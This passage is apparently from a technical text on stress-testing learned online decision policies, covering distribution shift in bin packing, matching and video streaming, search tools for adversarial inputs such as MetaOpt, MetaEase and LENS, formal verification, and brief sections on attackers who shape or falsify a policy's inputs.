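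The tester should also run a simple rule on the same instances as the policy. Some instances allow lower earnings under any rule, so the comparison helps to separate a poor instance from a poor decision. Using the same instances also shortens the test. If the daily earnings of two rules have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, comparing them on the same days takes a twentieth as many days as comparing them equally precisely on separate days.

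In the one-unit sale, the learned rule has a reservation price of 90 and the simple rule has a reservation price of 10. In training, the seller receives an offer of 20 and then one of 90 on 99% of days, and only an offer of 20 on the rest. A rule's lowest ratio is the smallest fraction of the day's best offer that it earns on any day.

| Change | Mean earnings, learned rule | Mean earnings, simple rule | Lowest ratio, learned rule | Lowest ratio, simple rule |
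|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.11 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Every offer 10% higher | 98.02 | 22 | 0.045 | 0.22 |
| Every offer 1% lower | 1 | 19.80 | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| Offers in reverse order | 89.11 | 89.30 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Sale closes after the first offer | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |

The learned rule passes if it is tested only with higher offers, but it fails when offers fall by 1%. Testers should therefore vary each condition in both directions, starting with small changes. When the order of offers is reversed, the learned rule earns the same amount but no longer beats the simple rule, which now accepts the offer of 90. When the sale closes early, the learned rule's mean falls from 89.11 to 1, while its lowest ratio stays at 0.05. A report that gave only the mean, or only the worst instance, would miss one of these failures.

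The tester should report the mean, a low percentile and the worst instance separately for each condition. With 1,000 instances per condition, the first percentile depends on the ten worst, so lower percentiles are mostly noise. The worst instance is also worth saving, because replaying it often shows which decision went wrong.

A test set from the training generator covers only the first row of the table. It can show whether the policy has memorized its training instances, because the test sequences are new. But every test day is one of the same two types as the training days, so no number of test days can distinguish a reservation price of 21 from one of 90.

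### Packing rules that lost their lead

Some of the clearest evidence comes from studies of online bin packing, where the learned rules are short programs produced without reinforcement learning. A language model writes many candidate programs, and an evolutionary procedure keeps those that pack a set of training instances into the fewest bins. As in reinforcement learning, selection depends on average results over training instances, so the same weakness can arise.

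Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five such rules. Three came from FunSearch, the system that made the approach well known, and two from a successor called Evolution of Heuristics. They compared these with five hand-designed rules, including *first fit*, which puts each item into the first bin with room, and *best fit*, which chooses the fullest bin with room. They ran all ten rules on 6,064 instances from 12 public datasets and measured the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound. This bound is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. It may be unattainable, so the differences between rules are more informative than the percentages themselves.

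The evolved rules had a large lead on instances from their training distributions. One FunSearch rule, which Sim and colleagues call FSW, was evolved on item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which is often used to model real job sizes. On new instances of 5,000 items from that distribution, FSW used 0.69% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 4.14% for best fit. Across the 12 other datasets, its average excess was 113%, compared with 5.9% for best fit. It was the worst of the ten rules on all 12, including one with sizes from a Weibull distribution with different parameters.

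The performance of the other evolved rules dropped less. Best fit came first or tied for first on ten of the 12 datasets. FS2, an evolved rule, won one of the remaining two but did poorly overall, and a rule called EoC won the other and came fourth overall. FS1, a FunSearch rule evolved on item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, won no dataset outright but stayed close to best fit on most of them and ranked second overall.

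Sim and colleagues ranked the rules by their results on whole datasets. Averaging over all instances instead would have given 63% of the weight to one randomly generated collection, which supplies 3,840 of the 6,064 instances.

They also retuned the numerical constants in four of the evolved programs, which made little difference on the benchmark. The average excess got 2.5% worse for FS1 and 0.9% better for FSW, with the other two in between. They suggest that these rules are too specialized for any amount of tuning to help. The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because they tuned the constants on new instances from the original training distributions and did not test whether tuning on the new distributions would have restored the lead.

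A further experiment tested the effect of item order separately from that of item size. An evolutionary program drew item sizes evenly between 20 and 100 and searched for orders that made one chosen rule beat all the others. On the 800 instances designed for other rules to win, FS1 and FS2 used at most 5% more bins than the winning rule. Both had trained on these sizes, so even unfavourable orders did them little harm. FS2 lost its advantage on the benchmark datasets, where the sizes differ, and Sim and colleagues conclude that such rules generalize within a size distribution but not across distributions.

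### Why one packing rule held up

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what FS1 does. Its program is a list of conditions on the space that an item would leave in a bin. With a capacity of 150, the rule acts roughly as follows:

1. If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, use the bin with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, use the first bin in which the item would leave more than 21 units, opening a new bin if necessary.

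The rule therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units. This makes sense when the smallest item has size 20, because most of those gaps are too small for any later item. With 500 items per instance, the rule used about 2% fewer bins than best fit.

The same explanation implies that the rule's advantage should disappear on short sequences, because leaving a larger gap is useful only if enough items follow to fill it. When Herrmann and Pallez shortened the sequences and kept everything else the same, best fit was better on average below 90 items. The rule was trained on instances of 120 items each, so an operator whose sequences were just over a quarter shorter would do worse on average by switching from best fit to the rule.

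Smaller items also remove the advantage. If every item has size 1, FS1 fills each bin to 128 while best fit fills each to 150, so FS1 uses about 17% more bins. The loss is limited because each bin wastes only 22 units, which hardly matters in a bin of capacity 10,000. In bins that large, the rule behaves almost like first fit, which probably explains why it held up across the benchmark. FSW is more complex. Its program subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list, so a decision can depend on the arbitrary order in which the program stores the bins.

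Herrmann and Pallez then wrote simple rules with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. An item goes into the tightest bin if it would leave at most *a* units free there. Otherwise, the rule considers only bins in which the item would leave at least about *b* units free, and chooses among them by a standard method such as first fit. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, one such rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FS1 on FS1's training distribution. Another version used 0.12% fewer bins than FSW on FSW's training distribution, which is effectively a tie.

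The simple rules also matched or beat the evolved ones on several other uniform and Weibull distributions. But Herrmann and Pallez chose a and b separately for each distribution, while the evolved programs kept their original constants. Their results show that searching over two numbers, which takes minutes on a laptop, can replace a computationally heavy search over programs, but not that a simple rule with fixed a and b still performs well when the distribution changes. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that any one choice of a and b is specialized too.

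For bins of capacity c, they also show that their rules can use c/(c − b) times as many bins as the optimum when every item is small. With b = 24 and c = 150, this ratio is about 1.19, but it is the loss on one family of instances, not a performance guarantee. The earlier example with two items of size 0.4 already shows that any deterministic packer has a worst-case ratio of at least 3/2.

### Relabelling the items in a matching problem

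Alomrani and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and in one test they permuted the fixed items, which is like listing the same advertisers in a different order. This change should not matter. The offline optimum stays the same, and so does the greedy rule's total weight, apart from ties.

The best policy on two of the three datasets for edge-weighted matching was a network with one input position for each fixed item. Such a network can learn that the item in position 3 tends to receive heavy edges later, and leave it unmatched until then. That knowledge becomes misleading when position 3 refers to a different item. After the items were permuted, a second network performed far better. It applies the same calculation to each item separately, so the order of the list cannot affect its choices.

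A tester who ranked the policies only on the original datasets would have chosen the first network, which depends on the order of the list. That ranking is still right for an operator whose advertisers never change, and Alomrani and colleagues recommend the first network for such cases. But the first network has a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot run if an advertiser joins. The second accepts any number of items, so it can at least be tested on problems of different sizes.

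The learned policies were compared with plain greedy and with a rule that takes the heaviest available edge only if its weight exceeds a threshold tuned on the training set. The threshold rule did well against plain greedy, so part of the learned policies' advantage over greedy comes from skipping low-value matches. The learned policies still beat the threshold rule, most clearly on graphs with strong regularities. On random graphs with 100 fixed items and 100 arrivals, where skipping an arrival rarely helps, they did about as well as greedy, so an operator whose volume falls to that level would gain little from them.

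### Video streaming outside the simulator

The tests described so far change the instances but keep the same simulator. Researchers have also compared results in a simulated network with results in live use for Pensieve, a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose the quality of streamed video.

A streaming service divides a video into pieces a few seconds long and offers each at several levels of compression. Choosing a level for each piece is an online problem because the service must decide before it knows how fast the viewer's connection will be. The scarce resource is that connection, and if a large piece arrives too slowly, the buffer runs empty and the video stalls. Pensieve's neural network learned to make these choices in a simulator that replays recorded connection speeds.

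Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, built a public website called Puffer that streams live television, and assigned each visit at random to one of five algorithms. Buffer-based control, the simplest, relies mainly on how many seconds of video the viewer has in reserve. Two versions of model predictive control estimate the connection speed from the last five pieces of video and plan a few pieces ahead. Fugu, the team's own system, uses the same kind of planner with a neural network that predicts download times, which they trained by supervised learning on data from Puffer. The main analysis covers eight months and 637,189 streams.

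| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| Model predictive control | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| Buffer-based control | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| Model predictive control, robust version | 0.12% | 16.01 |

Pensieve delivered lower picture quality than buffer-based control. It spent slightly less time stalled (0.17% against 0.19%), but the 95% confidence intervals extend 13–21% to either side of each figure, so the difference may be due to chance. The policy did not collapse, but it lost its advantage over the simple buffer-based rule. These figures are averages over many viewers, so they do not measure a worst case.

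Pensieve had done better in simulation. The preprint of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) describes a test bed that replays recorded speeds, much as Pensieve's developers had done. Pensieve stalled the least of all the algorithms there. A version of Fugu trained in this test bed did far worse than every other algorithm on real connections. Fugu's predictor does not use reinforcement learning, so the problem is not confined to that method.

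Pensieve's result may also have causes other than changed conditions. Its training rewards a high data rate, but the trial scored picture quality, and the other four algorithms received information about picture quality that Pensieve did not. Pensieve's developers had also tested it mostly on a single video, whereas Puffer needed a version that handles many. Yan and colleagues say that Pensieve may still be useful for similar recorded videos on familiar networks.

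Yan and colleagues retrained one of the newer algorithms on connection speeds recorded at Puffer, and its results on Puffer stayed about the same, so unrepresentative recordings cannot be the whole explanation. Replaying a recording is also inaccurate. The speed of a real connection depends partly on the size of the file sent, so a different choice by the policy would have produced a different recording. A tester will not discover this error by varying the conditions inside a simulator that replays recordings, because every variation contains it.

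Pensieve's developers and others tested a similar policy on 30 million streams at Facebook. The data rate rose by 1.6%, with no detectable change in stalling. The original evaluation of Pensieve reported gains of 12–25%, but on a broader measure of quality.

Live trials are noisy. Only 4% of the streams in the main analysis stalled, and viewing times varied enormously. Yan and colleagues calculate that even with a year of video per algorithm, a 20% improvement in stalling would not be statistically detectable. In a simulator, two algorithms can face identical conditions, which removes most of this noise. This makes simulation better for finding which condition harms a policy, but a live trial is better for checking that the simulator resembles reality.

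A predictor moved from the test bed to the real network performed very badly, but months of ordinary change on the same website made no measurable difference. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu's predictor every day in case viewers or networks changed, and could not show any benefit over older versions.

### A learned rule that did not collapse

A more recent preprint, Pokou's *Learning-Augmented Online Allocation Under Unreliable Advice* (2026), also found a learned rule that held up under changed conditions. In its recommendation problem, users arrive one by one and a rule picks one film for each from a short list. The purely learned rule picks the film with the highest predicted rating, using a predictor trained by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Pokou changed the conditions in two ways, by drawing more users from a group with unusual tastes and by biasing the predictions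 for or against certain groups of films.

The table gives the average ratio to the best possible total, without any further noise in the predictions.

| Condition | Learned rule | Random choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.743 | 0.676 | 0.067 |
| Different mix of users | 0.905 | 0.811 | 0.094 |
| Biased predictions | 0.714 | 0.687 | 0.027 |

The learned rule and random choice both had higher ratios under the different mix of users, which means the new instances were easier. The learned rule's lead still grew a little. Biased predictions cut the lead by more than half without reversing it. They did more damage to the split of recommendations among film groups, where the largest gap between a group's share and its target grew from 2 to 59 percentage points.

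These results need confirmation. The preprint has one author and reports only averages, with no low percentiles or worst instances. Its main text describes data from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, but its data statement says all experiments used synthetic data.

However, there is good reason to expect such stability in this problem. If every prediction is within e of the true reward, the film with the highest prediction is at most 2e worse than the best one, since its prediction may be e too high and the best film's e too low. Over T users, the total loss is at most 2Te. In terms of the earlier bound on compounding errors, one wrong action loses only the reward of that step, because recommending a film to one user does not use it up for the next. Pokou leaves problems with hard capacity limits, where one mistake can lose more than that, to future work.

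## Searching for the inputs on which a policy does worst

Changing one condition at a time reveals only the weaknesses that a tester thinks of checking. A search program can find others, because it generates the instances itself. Its task is an optimization problem:

maximize OPT(I) − A(I) over all allowed instances I

The performance gap on an instance I is the offline optimum's result, OPT(I), minus the policy's, A(I). A tester who cares about the ratio can minimize A(I)/OPT(I) instead of maximizing the gap, and may find a different instance.

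The one-unit sale is simple enough to solve by hand. The learned rule accepts the first offer of 90 or more, and an unsold unit is worth 1. If the rule sells, it earns at least 90 and the best offer is at most 100, so the gap is at most 10. If it does not sell, it earns 1 and every offer was below 90, so the gap is below 89. If prices are in whole cents, the largest possible gap is 88.99, which occurs with a single offer of 89.99.

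Such a short argument is rarely possible for a network with thousands of parameters, so the tester needs a program to search for the worst inputs. Which program will work depends on whether the tester has a complete mathematical model of the policy, its source code, the gradients of its neural network, or only the ability to run it.

### Searching a complete mathematical model

Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, built MetaOpt, a tool that finds adversarial inputs for rules that can be written as an optimization problem or a set of constraints. Their main example is demand pinning, a hand-written rule that Microsoft has used to route traffic on its wide-area network. The rule sends every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path, then routes the larger demands optimally over the remaining capacity.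 It is not learned, and it is not online because it receives all demands at once, but it shows how badly an ordinary production rule can do.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and there are three demands: 50 from node 1 to node 3, 100 from node 1 to node 2, and 100 from node 2 to node 3. The links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 each have capacity 100, and a detour from 1 to 3 through two other nodes has capacity 50. Demand pinning sends the small demand through node 2. That leaves only 50 units of capacity on each of those links for the other two demands, so the network carries 150. If the small demand took the detour, the network would carry 250.

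Finding such demands automatically is a two-level problem. The outer problem is to choose the demands, and the inner problem is to route them, both with demand pinning and optimally. Standard solvers do not accept one optimization problem inside another, so MetaOpt replaces the inner problem with conditions that only its solution satisfies.

A single link shows why these conditions are necessary. Suppose a rule sends as much flow f as it can, subject to f ≤ d (the demand) and f ≤ c (the capacity). If the solver had only these two limits, it would set f to 0 in order to maximize the gap, and would report a failure that the rule never commits. The extra conditions are:

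λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, λ₁(d − f) = 0, λ₂(c − f) = 0, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least 0

At least one of the two λ's must be positive, so f must equal d or c. Since f cannot exceed either, it equals the smaller one, which is what the rule sends. The conditions that force this result are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which identify the solution of any convex problem that has at least one strictly feasible point. The optimum does not need them, because maximizing the gap already pushes its result as high as possible. The conditions slow the search because they contain products of unknowns and can give the rewritten problem ten times as many constraints as the original.

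On Cogentco, a large network, MetaOpt found demands for which demand pinning fell short of the optimum by 33.9% of total capacity. Limiting the search to realistic demands, in which few pairs of nodes communicate, reduced the gap by less than 1%. Namyar and colleagues conclude that demand pinning can need 30% more capacity than the optimum. Even a policy that is not learned can therefore have a serious weakness that its operator does not know about.

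The hand-written rule was easier to repair, however, because a neural network has no single line that one can edit to fix such a failure. The inputs that MetaOpt found showed that demand pinning does badly when small demands have long shortest paths. Namyar and his co-authors changed the rule to pin a demand only if its shortest path has few enough links, which made the gap 12.5 times smaller.

### Using source code and gradients

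MetaOpt cannot handle most learned policies, and even a simple instruction such as "route the largest 20% of demands first" is awkward to express as constraints. *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization* (Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues, 2026) presents *MetaEase*, a tool that needs only the rule's source code and a model of the optimum. MetaEase starts from some input, estimates which small change would increase the gap most, makes that change and repeats. To estimate how the rule's result responds, it runs the rule on 100 inputs in a small region around the current one and fits a smooth function to the results. It adjusts an approximate solution for the optimum as the input moves, rather than solving for the optimum again after every change.

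This kind of climbing can get stuck. Suppose the seller receives a single offer x and the search varies x. When x is at least 1 but below 90, the learned rule refuses the offer and the gap is x − 1, so a search that starts at 50 climbs towards 89. When x is 90 or more, the rule accepts and the gap is 0. A search that starts at 95 stops there because no small change in x increases the gap. MetaEase reduces this risk by analysing the branches in the code, such as "if the offer is at least 90", to generate a starting input for each path through the program. It then climbs within each path separately.

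A tester who has a neural network's parameters can directly calculate how the network responds to small changes. Training software calculates how each parameter affects the result, then adjusts the parameters to improve it. The same calculation, applied to the input, shows which change to the input would make the result worse. In *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, Namyar, Schapira and colleagues (2024) describe a "gray-box" tool that does not require a precise model of every component of a system. They used it to find that a learned routing system could do six times worse than the optimum, much worse than its developers had found.

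### Why random noise missed the failure

That system was DOTE, which Perry, Frujeri and colleagues designed to split traffic across a network's paths (*A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing*, 2023). DOTE uses the last 12 traffic measurements to set the split for the next few minutes before the new traffic arrives. The problem is therefore online, but all capacity is available again in the next period, so a poor decision affects only one period.

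Perry and her co-authors trained DOTE by following the gradient of the routing objective rather than by reinforcement learning, which they called "overkill" for this problem. They also tested a routing policy trained by reinforcement learning, and it did extremely badly even on a network with predictable traffic. They suggest that training difficulties may be the reason.

Two tests measured DOTE's robustness. The first multiplied each demand by an independent random factor. On GEANT, a 23-node network, DOTE stayed within 2% of the optimum computed with the demands known in advance when the factors varied by up to 10%, and within 3.8% when they varied by up to 35%. The second test ran DOTE for four weeks without retraining, and DOTE stayed within a few per cent of the optimum on average.

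These results are compatible with a sixfold failure because independent noise mostly cancels. If 20 equal demands share a link and each varies independently by up to 35%, the standard deviation of the total load is only about 4.5% of its mean. The probability that all 20 fall in the top tenth of their ranges is 10⁻²⁰. A search program can raise all 20 at once, and so can a real event that affects many customers.

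However, some of DOTE's shortfall may be unavoidable, because the optimum is computed from the next demands and DOTE has to choose without them. Perry and colleagues illustrate this with a small network. Nodes A and B can each reach node D directly or through node C, and the aim is to keep the load on the busiest link as low as possible. If only A or only B has a unit of traffic to send, it should send half directly, and the busiest link carries 0.5. If both have a unit to send, each should send two thirds directly, and the busiest link carries 0.67. For a system that sets the split in advance, the best compromise is to send 0.6 directly, which makes the busiest link 20% more loaded than necessary in both cases.

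To find failures that a better policy could have avoided, a tester can replace the optimum in the search with an expert algorithm that has the same information as the policy. MetaOpt can already compare two rules. In packet scheduling, for example, it found inputs on which the hand-written rule AIFO put packets out of priority order six times as often as SP-PIFO, another hand-written rule.

Later searches suggest that bad inputs for DOTE are not rare. *MetaEase* tested a version of DOTE trained to 99.95% accuracy on test data from Abilene, an 11-node network, and allowed each demand to reach twice the average link capacity. MetaEase found a gap of 73.1% of total link capacity, the gray-box tool found 71.8%, and trying random demands found 63.0%. In this case, a tester could have found most of the gap with a few lines of code, provided the test allowed demands that large.

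### Searching with inputs and outputs alone

An operator who rents a policy through a vendor's interface may be able to run it but not inspect it. Three simple methods need nothing more:

- Random search tries many allowed inputs and keeps the worst.
- Hill climbing makes small changes to one input and keeps those that increase the gap.
- Simulated annealing also accepts some changes that reduce the gap, mostly early on, so that it can leave a dead end.

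These methods can fail even on tiny problems. In a routing example from the *MetaEase* study with only five demands, four hill-climbing runs from random starting points took 20 minutes each and found no gap. A fifth run, from a hand-picked starting point, found a gap of 398 units in 5 minutes, on a network where each link has a capacity of 100. Someone who saw only the first four runs might have concluded that the routing rule was optimal.

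Alizadeh and colleagues, whose results on two language-model systems appeared earlier, use reinforcement learning for the search itself. Their tool, LENS, trains a second policy whose reward is the performance gap of the system under test. It works as follows:

1. The search policy receives the current input, such as a table of traffic demands, and proposes changes to several entries.
2. LENS replaces the changed input with the nearest allowed one. If the tester has capped the size of a demand, for example, this step brings any larger demand back to the cap.
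3. LENS runs the system under test and an optimal solver on this input, and gives the search policy the gap between them as its reward. It also stores the result, so that the search policy can learn from it repeatedly.
4. After many such changes, LENS works out which entries contribute most to the gap, freezes them, and continues the search over the rest.

In step 4, LENS tries several other allowed values for each entry, changing one entry at a time. The entry's score is the current gap minus the average gap after these replacements. Suppose the current gap is 40. If replacing the first demand gives gaps of 10, 15 and 20, the average is 15 and the score is 25, so LENS freezes that demand. If replacing the second demand gives gaps of 38, 40 and 42, the average is 40 and the score is 0, so LENS keeps changing it.

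Freezing prevents the search from undoing its earlier progress while it explores other entries. With the same search budget, LENS found gaps 50% to 1,000% larger than plain reinforcement learning did. The search spends most of its running time measuring gaps, because each measurement requires running both the system and an optimal solver. Measuring after every fourth change instead of every change made the search 2.8 times faster, but the gap it found was 13% smaller.

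### What LENS found

The most relevant of LENS's targets is Teal, a traffic-routing system trained by reinforcement learning. A neural network proposes how to split each demand over the available paths, and an iterative procedure then repairs any split that would exceed a link's capacity. Alizadeh and colleagues trained Teal until its accuracy on test data exceeded 99.5%, but LENS still found demands on which Teal fell short of the optimum by 64.7% of total link capacity. When the researchers kept the demands within limits taken from the training data, the largest gap was 9.4%.

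The two language-model systems are LMTE, which also routes traffic, and LLMCoSolver, which assigns 200 graphics processors to jobs. Of the three systems, Alizadeh and colleagues describe only Teal as based on reinforcement learning.

| System | Training | Largest gap, restricted inputs | Largest gap, unrestricted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teal | Reinforcement learning | 9.4% of link capacity | 64.7% of link capacity |
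| LMTE | Fine-tuning on 20,000 sets of traffic demands | 15.4% of link capacity | 57.5% of link capacity |
| LLMCoSolver | Fine-tuning on 500,000 random sets of jobs | over 100 units of throughput (test set: 4) | not given |

These percentages are shares of total link capacity, so they understate the share of traffic lost. Every unit of traffic uses capacity on at least one link, so even the optimum cannot carry more than the total capacity. Teal's gap of 64.7% therefore means that it carried at most 35.3% of what the optimum carried on the same demands. LMTE carried at most 42.5%.

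All three problems are offline in these tests, because each system receives all the demands or jobs before it decides. The optimum is computed from the same information, so the whole gap comes from the system's decisions. An online policy would face the same difficulty and also wouldn't know which requests come next.

The results restricted to demands within the training limits are probably more useful to an operator. Teal's worst known shortfall within those limits is roughly a seventh of its worst known shortfall without them, so an operator who can enforce such limits on incoming demands avoids the largest known failures. Even so, a system with over 99.5% accuracy on test data carried at least 9.4% less traffic than the optimum on demands that were individually ordinary.

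The size of the gap found also depends heavily on the search method. With inputs restricted, LENS found a gap for LMTE that was 180% larger than the largest found by random search, hill climbing or annealing. The simpler methods therefore found a gap of at most about 5.5%, so a tester using only those would have reported little more than a third of the shortfall that LENS found.

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran LENS on demand pinning, for which MetaOpt can compute the true maximum gap. LENS found the same gap without any information about how demand pinning works, though it took longer than MetaOpt. This is encouraging, but a neural network may respond to its inputs much more irregularly than demand pinning does, and the true maximum for Teal is unknown, so LENS's result there can't be compared with it.

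Published rankings of search tools also need careful reading. In the same experiment, on a network called B4, LENS found a gap 3.75 times as large as MetaEase did. MetaEase's developers report that it matched MetaOpt for demand pinning on B4. Both results may be correct, because the two studies allowed different demands and paths, and the LENS study also set a time limit.

### What a search proves

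The gap on a bad input is a lower bound on a deterministic policy's worst-case gap, and anyone can reproduce it by running the policy on the same input. An operator can add the input to a permanent test set or to the training data, but an attacker who can shape requests could use it too.

A tester estimates a randomized policy's gap on an input by averaging several runs. The estimate has some error, and a search for the largest gap tends to pick inputs where the estimate is too high. If 10,000 inputs all have the same true gap, the highest estimate will typically exceed it by nearly four standard errors. The tester should therefore measure the gap again on the chosen input, using new random draws.

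Even if a search finds no bad inputs, the policy's worst case can still be as bad as the problem allows. One of the rules in the *MetaEase* study routes the largest 20% of demands first and then fits in the rest. The table shows the largest gap each tool found for this rule. MetaOpt had four times as long to search.

| Network | MetaOpt | MetaEase |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 0.02% | 30% |
| B4 | 25.47% | 25.47% |
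| Uninett2010 | 0% | 12.86% |
| Cogentco | 0% | 4.36% |

MetaOpt's result of 0% on two networks did not mean that the rule was optimal there. MetaEase can also underestimate the worst-case gap. For demand pinning on Uninett2010, it found a gap only about 63% as large as the one MetaOpt found. A tester who has the resources should run more than one kind of search.

However, a solver that finishes on an exact model proves that no allowed input is worse than the one it reports. MetaOpt can establish a true maximum for some rules this way. If the solver stops early, it proves only the upper bound it has reached by then, which may be very loose.

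Random search also gives a limited guarantee about how often failures occur, but not about how bad they are. If a share 3/N of inputs is bad, N independent draws have about a 5% chance of missing all the bad ones, by the calculation used earlier for rare types of day. A tester who draws 10,000 inputs and sees no failure can therefore be 95% confident that failures make up at most 0.03% of inputs from that distribution. A failure that requires 20 demands to be high at once may be far rarer than that when demands are independent, yet occur as soon as they become correlated.

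### From one bad input to a region

A single bad input is easy to dismiss as a coincidence. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tool that looks for whole regions of bad inputs and for the decisions that cause the poor performance. The tool starts from an input that MetaOpt has found, extends it to a region, and tests statistically whether the gap between the rule and the optimum is larger inside the region than outside. It then compares the rule's decisions with the optimal ones on samples from the region. In the early version, this comparison took 20 minutes and 3,000 samples for each small example.

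One example is first fit, a bin-packing rule that puts each item into the first bin with room. MetaOpt found that items of 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a bin's capacity, in that order, make first fit use three bins when two would be enough. The rule puts the two small items together, and each large item then needs its own bin. The optimal packing puts one small item with each large one.

If the first item has any size above 0 and up to 49%, rather than exactly 1%, first fit still needs three bins and the optimum still needs two. More generally, the same failure occurs whenever two items of at most 49% each, which together take up more than 49% of a bin, come before two items of 51%. Two items of 30%, for example, cause it. An operator who sees only the original input might miss this and dismiss the failure because a 1% item seems too unusual to matter.

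### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification aims to determine whether a property holds for every allowed input at once. The tester states the property, such as "the policy accepts every offer of 90 or more", and a program either proves it or produces an input that violates it.

This search is feasible for neural networks because their most common kind of unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which units output 0, the whole network is a linear formula, which a solver can check over an entire range of inputs.

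Consider a very small network for the one-unit sale, which accepts an offer x if this score is positive:

score(x) = max(0, x − 80) − 3 × max(0, x − 88)

The network refuses 20 and accepts 90, so it earns the same 89.11 a day in training as the learned rule. To check whether it accepts every offer of 90 or more, we need to consider only the case where both units are on. The score is then (x − 80) − 3(x − 88) = 184 − 2x, which is 0 at x = 92 and negative for larger x. The network therefore doesn't accept every offer of 90 or more, and an offer of 92 is a counterexample.

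If training had produced a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 3, the score would be 0.5x − 36, which is positive for every x from 90 to 100. This algebra proves the property for all offers in that range, which no number of test runs could do.

Even then, the property does little to limit the worst case, since the network might still refuse an offer of 79 and receive nothing better. The tester has to find properties that imply a bound. In the sale, it is enough to prove that the policy accepts every offer of 25 or more and refuses every offer below 10, regardless of earlier offers. The earlier argument for reservation prices from 10 to 25 then shows that the policy earns at least 1/25 of the optimum on every sequence, however long. It is much harder to find properties of single decisions that together imply a useful bound for problems with many advertisers or servers.

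The main obstacle is computation, because each additional unit doubles the number of possible on–off patterns. The network above has two units and so at most four patterns. DOTE's standard network has five layers of 128 units, of which at least 512 are on–off units, giving about 10¹⁵⁴ possible patterns. Verification programs can rule out many patterns together, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the number of units. Checking a property of ten consecutive decisions requires ten linked copies of the network and a model of how each decision changes the remaining capacity.

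Some policies in use are small enough to verify. Eliyahu and co-authors (2021) verified policies trained by reinforcement learning for internet congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling. They proved that the policies met some of the requirements they had set and found counterexamples to others. Teal would be harder to verify, because a proof would have to cover both its neural network and the iterative procedure that repairs the network's output.

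## When someone shapes the inputs on purpose

A tester looks for bad inputs to repair or reject a policy. Other people may want the policy to fail, or may earn more when it decides badly. They usually control less of the input than a search program, which can set every entry of an instance. But they can also do things that a fixed list of requests can't represent, such as falsifying a measurement or adapting to the policy's decisions.

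### Three kinds of influence

Some attackers can choose which requests arrive and when. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes advertisers who repeatedly load or click a competitor's ads to use up its budget. The attacker then faces less competition and often pays less, because the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid. If the attacker bids 10, the targeted competitor bids 8 and a third advertiser bids 3, the attacker pays 8 while the competitor still has money, and 3 afterwards.

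Someone can alter what the policy observes without changing the requests. For example, a person with access to the monitoring system could make a busy server look idle, so that the policy sends it more jobs.

An attacker may also be a bidder, user or opponent who responds to what the policy does. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) considers an advertiser who misreports its budget to the program that bids on its behalf.

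Protection against one kind of influence does not carry over to the others, as the one-unit sale shows. A reservation price of 10 guarantees the seller a tenth of the best offer on every sequence, so an attacker who only chooses the offers cannot push the ratio lower. But an attacker who changes the stock record from 1 to 0 makes the seller's program refuse every offer. If someone offers 100, the seller is still left with 1, a hundredth of the optimum.

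A buyer can harm the seller without breaking the guarantee. Suppose she values the unit at 100, learns that the seller accepts 10, and offers 10. The seller receives the best offer of the day, so the ratio is 1 and the performance gap is 0, yet she would have paid 90 more. Double-checking the stock record would not prevent this.

### Why a bound on small errors is not a competitive ratio

Studies of altered observations usually ask how much a policy loses if each observed number is off by at most some small amount ε. Let A(I) be the policy's result on instance I with correct observations, and let A_ε(I) be its worst result under such errors. A bound on the loss has the form

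A_ε(I) ≥ A(I) − δ

The error bound compares the policy with itself, whereas a competitive ratio of c, meaning A(I) ≥ c × OPT(I), compares it with the offline optimum. A policy that ignores its observations and refuses every offer satisfies the error bound with δ = 0, but may earn only a hundredth of the offline optimum.

A less extreme policy has the same problem. Suppose training produces a reservation price of 55. On the training days, when the offers are 20 and 90, any observation error below 35 leaves every decision unchanged. A tester who altered observations only on those days would find the policy extremely robust. But if the only offer is 54, the seller refuses it and earns 1, a ratio of about 0.019, even with no observation error.

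If both inequalities hold for every allowed instance, they combine into A_ε(I) ≥ c × OPT(I) − δ. An operator worried about bad sequences and bad measurements needs both proofs.

### Altered observations

The first experiments on altered observations used video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took policies trained with three reinforcement-learning algorithms to play four Atari games, and changed the screen image before it reached the network. Their method works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value makes the network's preferred action less likely, then shifts every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction.

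Each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. In many cases, a change of ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. Converting the image back to an ordinary 8-bit picture erases a change this small, so a person would see no difference.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. The network's input is four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the network's output were a weighted sum of these numbers, moving each by 0.001 in the harmful direction would change the output about 28 times as much as moving one typical number across its entire range. If the directions were random, the effect would typically be about 170 times smaller, so a test with random noise would miss the weakness, much as it did for the traffic-routing system DOTE.

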